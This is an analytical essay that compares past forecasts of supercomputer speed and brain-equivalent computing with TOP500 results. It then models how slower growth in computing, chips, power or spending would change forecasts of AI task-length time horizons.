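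Simon repeated both forecasts in July 2002, a month after the Earth Simulator had raised the record fivefold. He called the machine "a singular event" and expected growth to stay on its old curve. If he had restarted the trend from the new record, with performance growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, he would have expected 100 teraflops in early 2004, more than a year too early, and a petaflop in early 2008, which was about right. Ignoring the jump therefore made his 100-teraflop forecast more accurate but his petaflop forecast less accurate.

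The pause caused little error in these forecasts because it followed such a large jump. A line that starts at the CM-5's speed in 1993 and grows by a factor of 1.8 a year reaches the Earth Simulator's speed in spring 2004. That is almost two years after the machine reached it, but only half a year before Blue Gene/L took the record. A forecast based on this line would have been further off at the jump than at the end of the pause.

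Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, started from a speed of 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second in December 1997 and assumed that it would double every 12 or 18 months. At those rates, supercomputers would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2007, after about six doublings, and 10^17 between late 2013 and late 2021, after 16. These dates are slightly earlier than the ranges he published, but supercomputers reached both speeds within either set. From ASCI Red in November 1997 to Summit in June 2018, the record speed doubled every 15 months on average, halfway between his two assumptions. His wide ranges also helped, since the second covers most of a decade.

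Bostrom doubted that Moore's law could predict much beyond about 2012. The record began to grow more slowly the next year.

### The exaflop forecasts

Meuer gave more than one date for the first exaflop machine. In February 2008, HPCwire reported his forecast that it would arrive in November 2018, which implied a thousandfold rise in ten years. In his talk *The TOP500 Project* that October, Meuer (2008) pointed out that the first gigaflop, teraflop and petaflop machines had appeared in 1986, 1997 and 2008, eleven years apart. The next date in the series was 2019, which he marked with question marks and the name of Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who keeps running past the edge of a cliff.

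Meuer and Gietl (2012), in *Supercomputers*, kept the forecast date of 2019. They fitted a line to all 39 lists published by then and found that the record doubled every 13.2 months, which is growth by a factor of 1.88 a year. Over the next ten years it grew by a factor of only 1.52 a year. They had three times as many years of data as the editors had in 1999, but their forecast was worse because the growth rate changed soon afterwards.

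Meuer and Gietl found that the speed of the slowest machine on the list doubled every 13 months, or grew by a factor of 1.90 a year, and they expected it to reach a petaflop in 2016. The machine's growth had been slower since 2008, but they fitted a single line to 19 years of data, which hid the change. At the later rate of 1.55 a year, the slowest machine would have gone from 60.8 teraflops in June 2012 to a petaflop in late 2018, about half a year before it did. That rate comes from lists up to 2014, so a forecaster in 2012 would have had less evidence for it. The record speed, by contrast, was still doubling every year.

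Meuer knew that the trend might not last. In a 2012 talk at the House of Lords, he said that computing was approaching the limits of Moore's law but that no one knew when it would reach them (Computer Weekly, *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade*).

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) plotted the estimated Linpack speeds of the fastest computers over 50 years, then added two machines under construction and an exaflop machine that IBM was discussing for 2019. He expected the trend to continue until about 2020. At the end of 2020, the record was 0.442 exaflops, a little under half of what he had forecast.

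Two other ways of counting make these forecasts look more accurate. If one of China's unlisted machines reached an exaflop in 2021, each exaflop forecast was about a year closer than the table shows. Fugaku passed an exaflop in 2020 on HPL-AI, the lower-precision version of Linpack, according to slides from the Russian Supercomputing Days conference. Legg's date was right by that measure, but he had plotted ordinary Linpack speeds.

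### Trends and announced machines

The table compares four announced plans with forecasts from the trend. The trend date for 30 teraflops comes from the CM-5 line with growth by a factor of 1.8 a year, and the other trend dates are published forecasts.

| Speed | Announced plan | Trend forecast | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 teraflops | Earth Simulator, by 2002 | Early 2004 | June 2002 |
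| 100 teraflops | ASCI, April 2003 | 2005 | June 2005 |
| 1 petaflop | IBM's Blue Gene, around 2005 | About 2009 | June 2008 |
| 1 exaflop | US Energy Department, 2018 | Late 2018 to 2020 | June 2022 |

The trend gave better forecasts for 100 teraflops and a petaflop, and a slightly better one for an exaflop, but it did not predict the Earth Simulator. Plans usually give peak speeds, but measuring the outcomes by peak speed would not change any of the dates in the last column.

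In a postscript in August 2000, Bostrom wrote that IBM was working on Blue Gene, a machine due around 2005 that would perform more than 10^15 operations a second, and that hardware seemed to be advancing faster than expected. Reaching a petaflop in 2005 would have required the record of June 2000 to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, far faster than any growth the TOP500 had sustained over five years. IBM delivered a Blue Gene machine on schedule, but TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) gives its speed as 280.6 teraflops.

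The same plan may explain the error in Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which cited the petaflop Blue Gene as a sign that supercomputers would reach 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by 2010. The plan left five years for a 20-fold rise from one petaflop. The record rose more than 20-fold in the five years from June 2008 to June 2013. Kurzweil's implied growth rate was therefore about right, and his three-year error matches the delay in the first petaflop machine.

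Plans became more reliable as delivery approached. In February 2008, HPCwire expected IBM to complete the petaflop Roadrunner that year, and Roadrunner entered the June list. Slides for Russian Supercomputing Days (2021) gave official exaflop dates of 2021 for China and 2021 to 2022 for the United States, and Frontier met the US date. But in December 2009, Legg expected IBM's 20-petaflop machine in "a year and a bit". Sequoia, which had that peak speed, entered the list two and a half years after that forecast.

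### Estimates of the brain's computing power

To forecast when computers would match the brain, the AI writers also had to estimate how much computing the brain does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

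1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec compared this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, one-thirtieth of his brain estimate. He thought Kasparov might use his brain at one-thirtieth of its full efficiency when playing chess. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured that efficiency.

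Bostrom took 10^14 as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. This comes to 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. Kurzweil assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16.

These estimates are for imitating the brain at different levels of detail. Moravec's figure is for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom's upper bound is for simulating every neuron separately, in simplified form. Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, gives 10^14 to 10^16 for reproducing the brain's functions, but about 10^19 for simulating the detailed behaviour of neurons. Bostrom's 2005 postscript gives a similar figure, 2 × 10^19,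 for the level of detail planned by the Blue Brain project in Switzerland.

The highest and lowest estimates for the brain differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The supercomputer record takes 18 years to rise that much if it grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, and 36 years at the rate since 2013. Uncertainty about the brain therefore affects the date much more than the errors of two or three years in the speed forecasts. Kurzweil argued that even a large error in his brain estimate would shift his dates by relatively few years, but that depends on growth staying fast.

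Estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI also changed. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he started with 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s, moved to 10^13 in the mid-1980s and then settled on 10^14. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 before 2010. Virginia Tech built one that fast for about $6 million by 2004, but by then he thought human-level AI needed ten times the speed.

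### From fast hardware to AI

Bostrom, Kurzweil and Legg all pointed out that matching the brain's speed would not by itself produce AI. Bostrom guessed in 1997 that neuroscientists would need about 15 years to learn enough about the brain for programmers to imitate its basic principles. Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software about ten years after a $1,000 computer matched the brain. Legg thought computing power would probably stop being the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would help them search and let them use less efficient algorithms.

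The supercomputer speed record passed Moravec's estimate in June 2005. Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI that October, and no major one in March 2008. So one computer with that speed was not enough to produce general AI. But this does not show that the estimate was too low, because Livermore had bought Blue Gene/L for nuclear weapons work, and nobody knew how to write the efficient brain-like programs that Moravec had assumed in his estimate.

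Moravec had expected this delay because he thought owners would not use a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so AI researchers would have to wait for cheaper machines. Bostrom allowed up to ten extra years for the necessary speed to reach AI laboratories. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the forecast, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to any researcher. He argued that if it depended on the typical one, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest should greatly speed up progress.

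The supercomputer record is a poor guide to the computers that AI researchers use. Moravec recalls that their machines stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades, until around 1990, because they bought cheaper computers as prices fell. Later, the computation used in AI grew faster than the record. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, cites a 2018 OpenAI finding that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had risen 300,000-fold since 2012. The record rose only sevenfold between November 2012 and June 2018. Training runs can also grow by lasting longer, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but longer runs cannot explain most of such a large difference.

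Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware has held up fairly well. He expected computers that ran 10^14 instructions a second to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. In March 2025, 10^14 operations a second cost about $3,500 on the AI supercomputer Colossus, based on its estimated cost and 16-bit peak speed. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second around 2023. At Colossus's price, that speed cost about $700,000. Kurzweil had assumed that special circuits for brain-like calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

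The AI forecasts were much less certain than the hardware forecasts. In 2008 Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent, where superintelligence means AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Legg thought roughly human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, and he was 90 percent confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

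### Legg's forecast for 2030

Legg also expected computers to reach 10^20 FLOPS before 2030, even if growth slowed somewhat after 2020. To go from 10^18 in 2020 to 10^20 in 2030, performance must grow by a factor of 1.58 a year, so he had allowed for growth well below the earlier factor of 1.9 a year.

The forecast will almost certainly fail on Linpack. To reach 10^20 flops by the end of 2029, the record would have to rise 45-fold from LineShine's 2.2 exaflops in November 2026, or by a factor of 3.4 a year. At the average rate since 2013, a factor of 1.38 a year, it would get there around 2038. Counting AI machines that are not on the list would not close the gap, since Colossus would probably have scored no more than about 9 exaflops on Linpack in early 2025.

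By March 2025, Colossus had reached twice Legg's figure in the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI. This is a peak speed at a quarter of Linpack's precision, so it does not meet the forecast as he made it. But Legg wanted to know how much computing power would be available for AI, and for that purpose his forecast came true almost five years early.

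## What a pause in computing would do to AI forecasts

Many current AI forecasts extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, not the trend in computer speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls this length the time horizon. It estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, has an AI model try the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This is the time human experts need for tasks of that difficulty, not the time GPT-5 spends on them.

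From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. The computing power that companies used to develop AI also grew exponentially over that period, so anyone who extends the horizon trend is in effect assuming that this growth will continue.

### A model of computing and time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if computing grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon Y depends on the computing power used for training, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

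Y = F(A × C).

If A doubles, a model trained on the same computers does as well as if it had used twice the computing power. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the computing power used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Growth therefore slows as algorithms get better, unless researchers keep getting more computing power for experiments. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

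If a company always divides its computing between training and experiments in the same proportions, the growth rates are related by

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing,

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1 percent rise in training computing. With the paper's values for OpenAI, γ = 0.454 and λ/β = 0.95, the multiplier is 0.89. Horizons should thus grow almost as fast as computing, and from 2018 to 2025 OpenAI's did.

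If the growth rate of computing halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. Both rates are logarithmic, so halving one means taking the square root of the yearly growth factor. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. At half the rate, it doubles every 14 months and grows by a factor of 1.8 a year.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing small and large versions of two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Algorithms hardly differ within a family, so the comparison isolates the effect of computing. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of training computing, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. Two families are weak evidence, and the Qwen horizons were estimates from other benchmarks.

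Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in computing slows around 2028, the model predicts that AI that succeeds half the time on one-month tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. If the levelling off at the top is real, the delays would be even longer.

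The one-month dates already look too late. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away, so AI would reach it in spring 2028 at seven months per doubling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, which would bring the date forward to mid-2027. In that case, a slowdown that began in 2028 would delay only later milestones.

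The faster doubling is also hard to reconcile with the model, which would require growth in computing to have sped up by the same proportion. Sales of AI chips show no such acceleration. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that they have grown more slowly since 2024 than during a surge in 2023. The doubling may have sped up because companies moved more of their computing into reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns by trial and error. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing.

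### What a two-year pause would do

If computing stopped growing, the long-run formula would give no growth in the horizon. But algorithms would keep improving for a while, because researchers would still have their existing computers. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) guessed that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies froze computing and hiring.

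The second equation gives an estimate of the effect. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Without a pause, the horizon would rise 11-fold in two years. During a two-year pause, it would rise 1.9-fold if the rate of algorithmic progress halves after one year without new computing, or 2.3-fold if the rate takes two and a half years to halve.

As with the supercomputer record, later milestones are eventually delayed by the full two years unless computing catches up with its old trend. In this model, better algorithms cannot make up for the lost computing, because the computing available for experiments eventually limits how much algorithms can improve.

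### If AI does the research

The model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing for experiments and not on the number of researchers. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms ever faster without needing more computers. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until such a process begins. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, using OpenAI's numbers, which grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. In this version, halving the growth of computing slows the horizon's growth by 45 percent instead of 50. If AI could do the researchers' work, research labour could grow much faster than that, and a shortage of computing would matter less.

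The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It attributed most of the speedup to AI doing research and was confident that the computing used for training had not started growing faster. It found no sign that computing would hold back progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

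Training is only part of a company's computing, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Allowing for growth in research computing reduces AI's share of the speedup from 80 percent to less than half. If this estimate is right, a pause in computing would slow AI research even if AI did most of the work.

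By the same formula, a company with half the research computing it would otherwise have had needs 2^(0.45/0.55) = 1.8 times as much labour to keep up its pace. With a tenth of the computing, it needs 6.6 times as much. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If taken literally, that would make up for even the tenfold cut, but the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. The formula also assumes that labour can always replace computing, which is doubtful when computing is very scarce, because researchers cannot tell which ideas work without testing them.

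An earlier METR test included the cost of experiments as well as the cost of running the AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model. The best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, though newer models may do better. Human volunteers had spent roughly $2,500 worth of time for each 1 percent gain.

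### Construction times and electricity

Epoch AI expects growth in computing to slow because larger projects take longer. Investors do not know how much AI will earn, so they are likely to pay for one stage and then wait for the results before deciding on the next, and this wait is longer for larger projects.

| What the company needs | Spending on computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
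| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On this estimate, every tenfold rise in computing adds about a year to lead times. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing, and the amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. The estimate is rough, as the same article elsewhere gives a figure of eight months per tenfold rise and notes that the true figure could be four months. Some companies also build much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished Colossus in 122 days.

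The closest historical parallel is the late 1990s, when the supercomputer record depended on deliveries to the American weapons laboratories, and one late machine could keep it flat. AI companies, however, have many projects under way at once, and they open large sites one building at a time, much as Livermore added racks to Blue Gene/L. Longer lead times are therefore more likely to slow growth gradually than to stop it, though they had not visibly slowed the largest sites by November 2026.

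Electricity may be a harder limit. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They think the industry can probably supply the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses that much power. Companies could avoid part of the problem by training one model at several sites.

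If the power use of AI machines stopped growing, their speed could grow only about as fast as their efficiency, as happened to the record supercomputers after 2013. But the American government chose the power limit for its exaflop machines, whereas AI companies are willing to pay for far more power, so the growth of their machines' power use depends on how quickly power plants and grid connections can be built.

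### Chips and money

AI chips also need fast memory and packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. A second commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that AI used only 5 to 10 percent of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. AI could therefore take over capacity from other products as fast as suppliers could provide memory and packaging. Once that capacity runs out, more chips will require new factories, and the second commenter expected growth in AI chip production to fall from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.3. The commenter who discussed a freeze expected a shortage of factory capacity around 2028.

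Demand already exceeds supply. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. IRIB News reported in Persian that Amazon's chief executive expects shortages to continue in 2027.

The nearest parallel is the 1970s, when a shortage of parts held back ILLIAC IV and few companies were building other very large computers. AI has many more buyers, but they depend on the same few suppliers, so a problem at TSMC would affect most of them at once. However, customers who will pay high prices also give suppliers a reason to expand, which a handful of government laboratories could not give them.

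Nesov's own argument is about money. He compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Computing power would rise about 160-fold in those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a training system was growing 2.35-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion very unlikely unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then.

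If spending stops rising, computing can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which Nesov estimates increases by a factor of 1.4 a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold rise he expects from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years. The first commenter thought that if growth in computing slowed sharply by 2029, the effect on AI progress would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032.

The table applies the model of Whitfill and colleagues to four such slowdowns, starting from a horizon that doubles every seven months. The third row uses a faster rate of chip improvement, 49 percent a year since 2023, from Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*.

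| Cause of the slowdown | Growth in computing before | Growth in computing after | New doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use stops growing | 2.5 | 1.34 | 22 months |
| Spending stops growing (Nesov) | 3.55 | 1.4 | 26 months |
| Spending stops growing, chips improve faster | 3.55 | 1.49 | 22 months |
| Chip production slows (second commenter) | 3.4 | 1.56 | 19 months |

Spending has risen quickly since Nesov wrote in 2025. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to IRIB News, more than Nesov's 2028 system would cost. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, rose 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If such growth continues, companies could afford larger systems for longer than Nesov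 expected.

### Would a flat year mean anything?

Growth in supercomputer performance recovered after most of the pauses, which is some reason to ignore a single flat year. A year without a larger AI data centre could likewise result from a few late deliveries. AI companies have a stronger reason to end a pause than government laboratories had, because they lose sales when they run short of computing.

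The case for a lasting slowdown is that most of the growth in the leading AI machines has come from higher spending. Growth in ordinary supercomputers slowed for good after 2008, when buyers stopped adding processors as quickly, and AI's reliance on spending makes it more exposed to such a change. If the cost of a training system kept rising at Nesov's rate, it would pass $4 trillion in 2032. Revenue can delay the limit on spending by some years, but no industry can more than double its spending every year for long.

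The two arguments apply to different periods. A limit to spending in the 2030s does not imply that a flat year in 2027 is the start of it, and a quick recovery from that flat year would not remove the limit.

### Has AI progress already begun to level off?

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a levelling curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential one. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

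The sigmoid had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential. The comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose their curve to minimize that error, while METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues also tested each curve on the data used to fit it. METR objects that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

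Their second model multiplies two sigmoids, one for the basic ability of language models and one for the gain from training them to reason step by step. The first has its inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. They prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids can grow roughly exponentially until the last inflection and then flatten, so continued growth requires new breakthroughs. Supercomputers had a similar history. After clock speeds stopped rising, additional processors and accelerators sustained growth for some years.

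Later models have ruled out the single sigmoid. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, and GPT-5 appeared two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passed close to GPT-5, its ceiling was at most about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper did not include, had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Lee's range for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, is entirely above the ceiling. METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

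The two-part model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, but by then METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the leading models reliably. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of October, Metavert lists no horizons for newer leading models.

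Other measures show no plateau. The Indian Express reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and that the company's latest internal model finished training in September or October 2026. The most sceptical evidence is in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which finds that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. It still grew during those months, when the two-part model predicted that progress would flatten.
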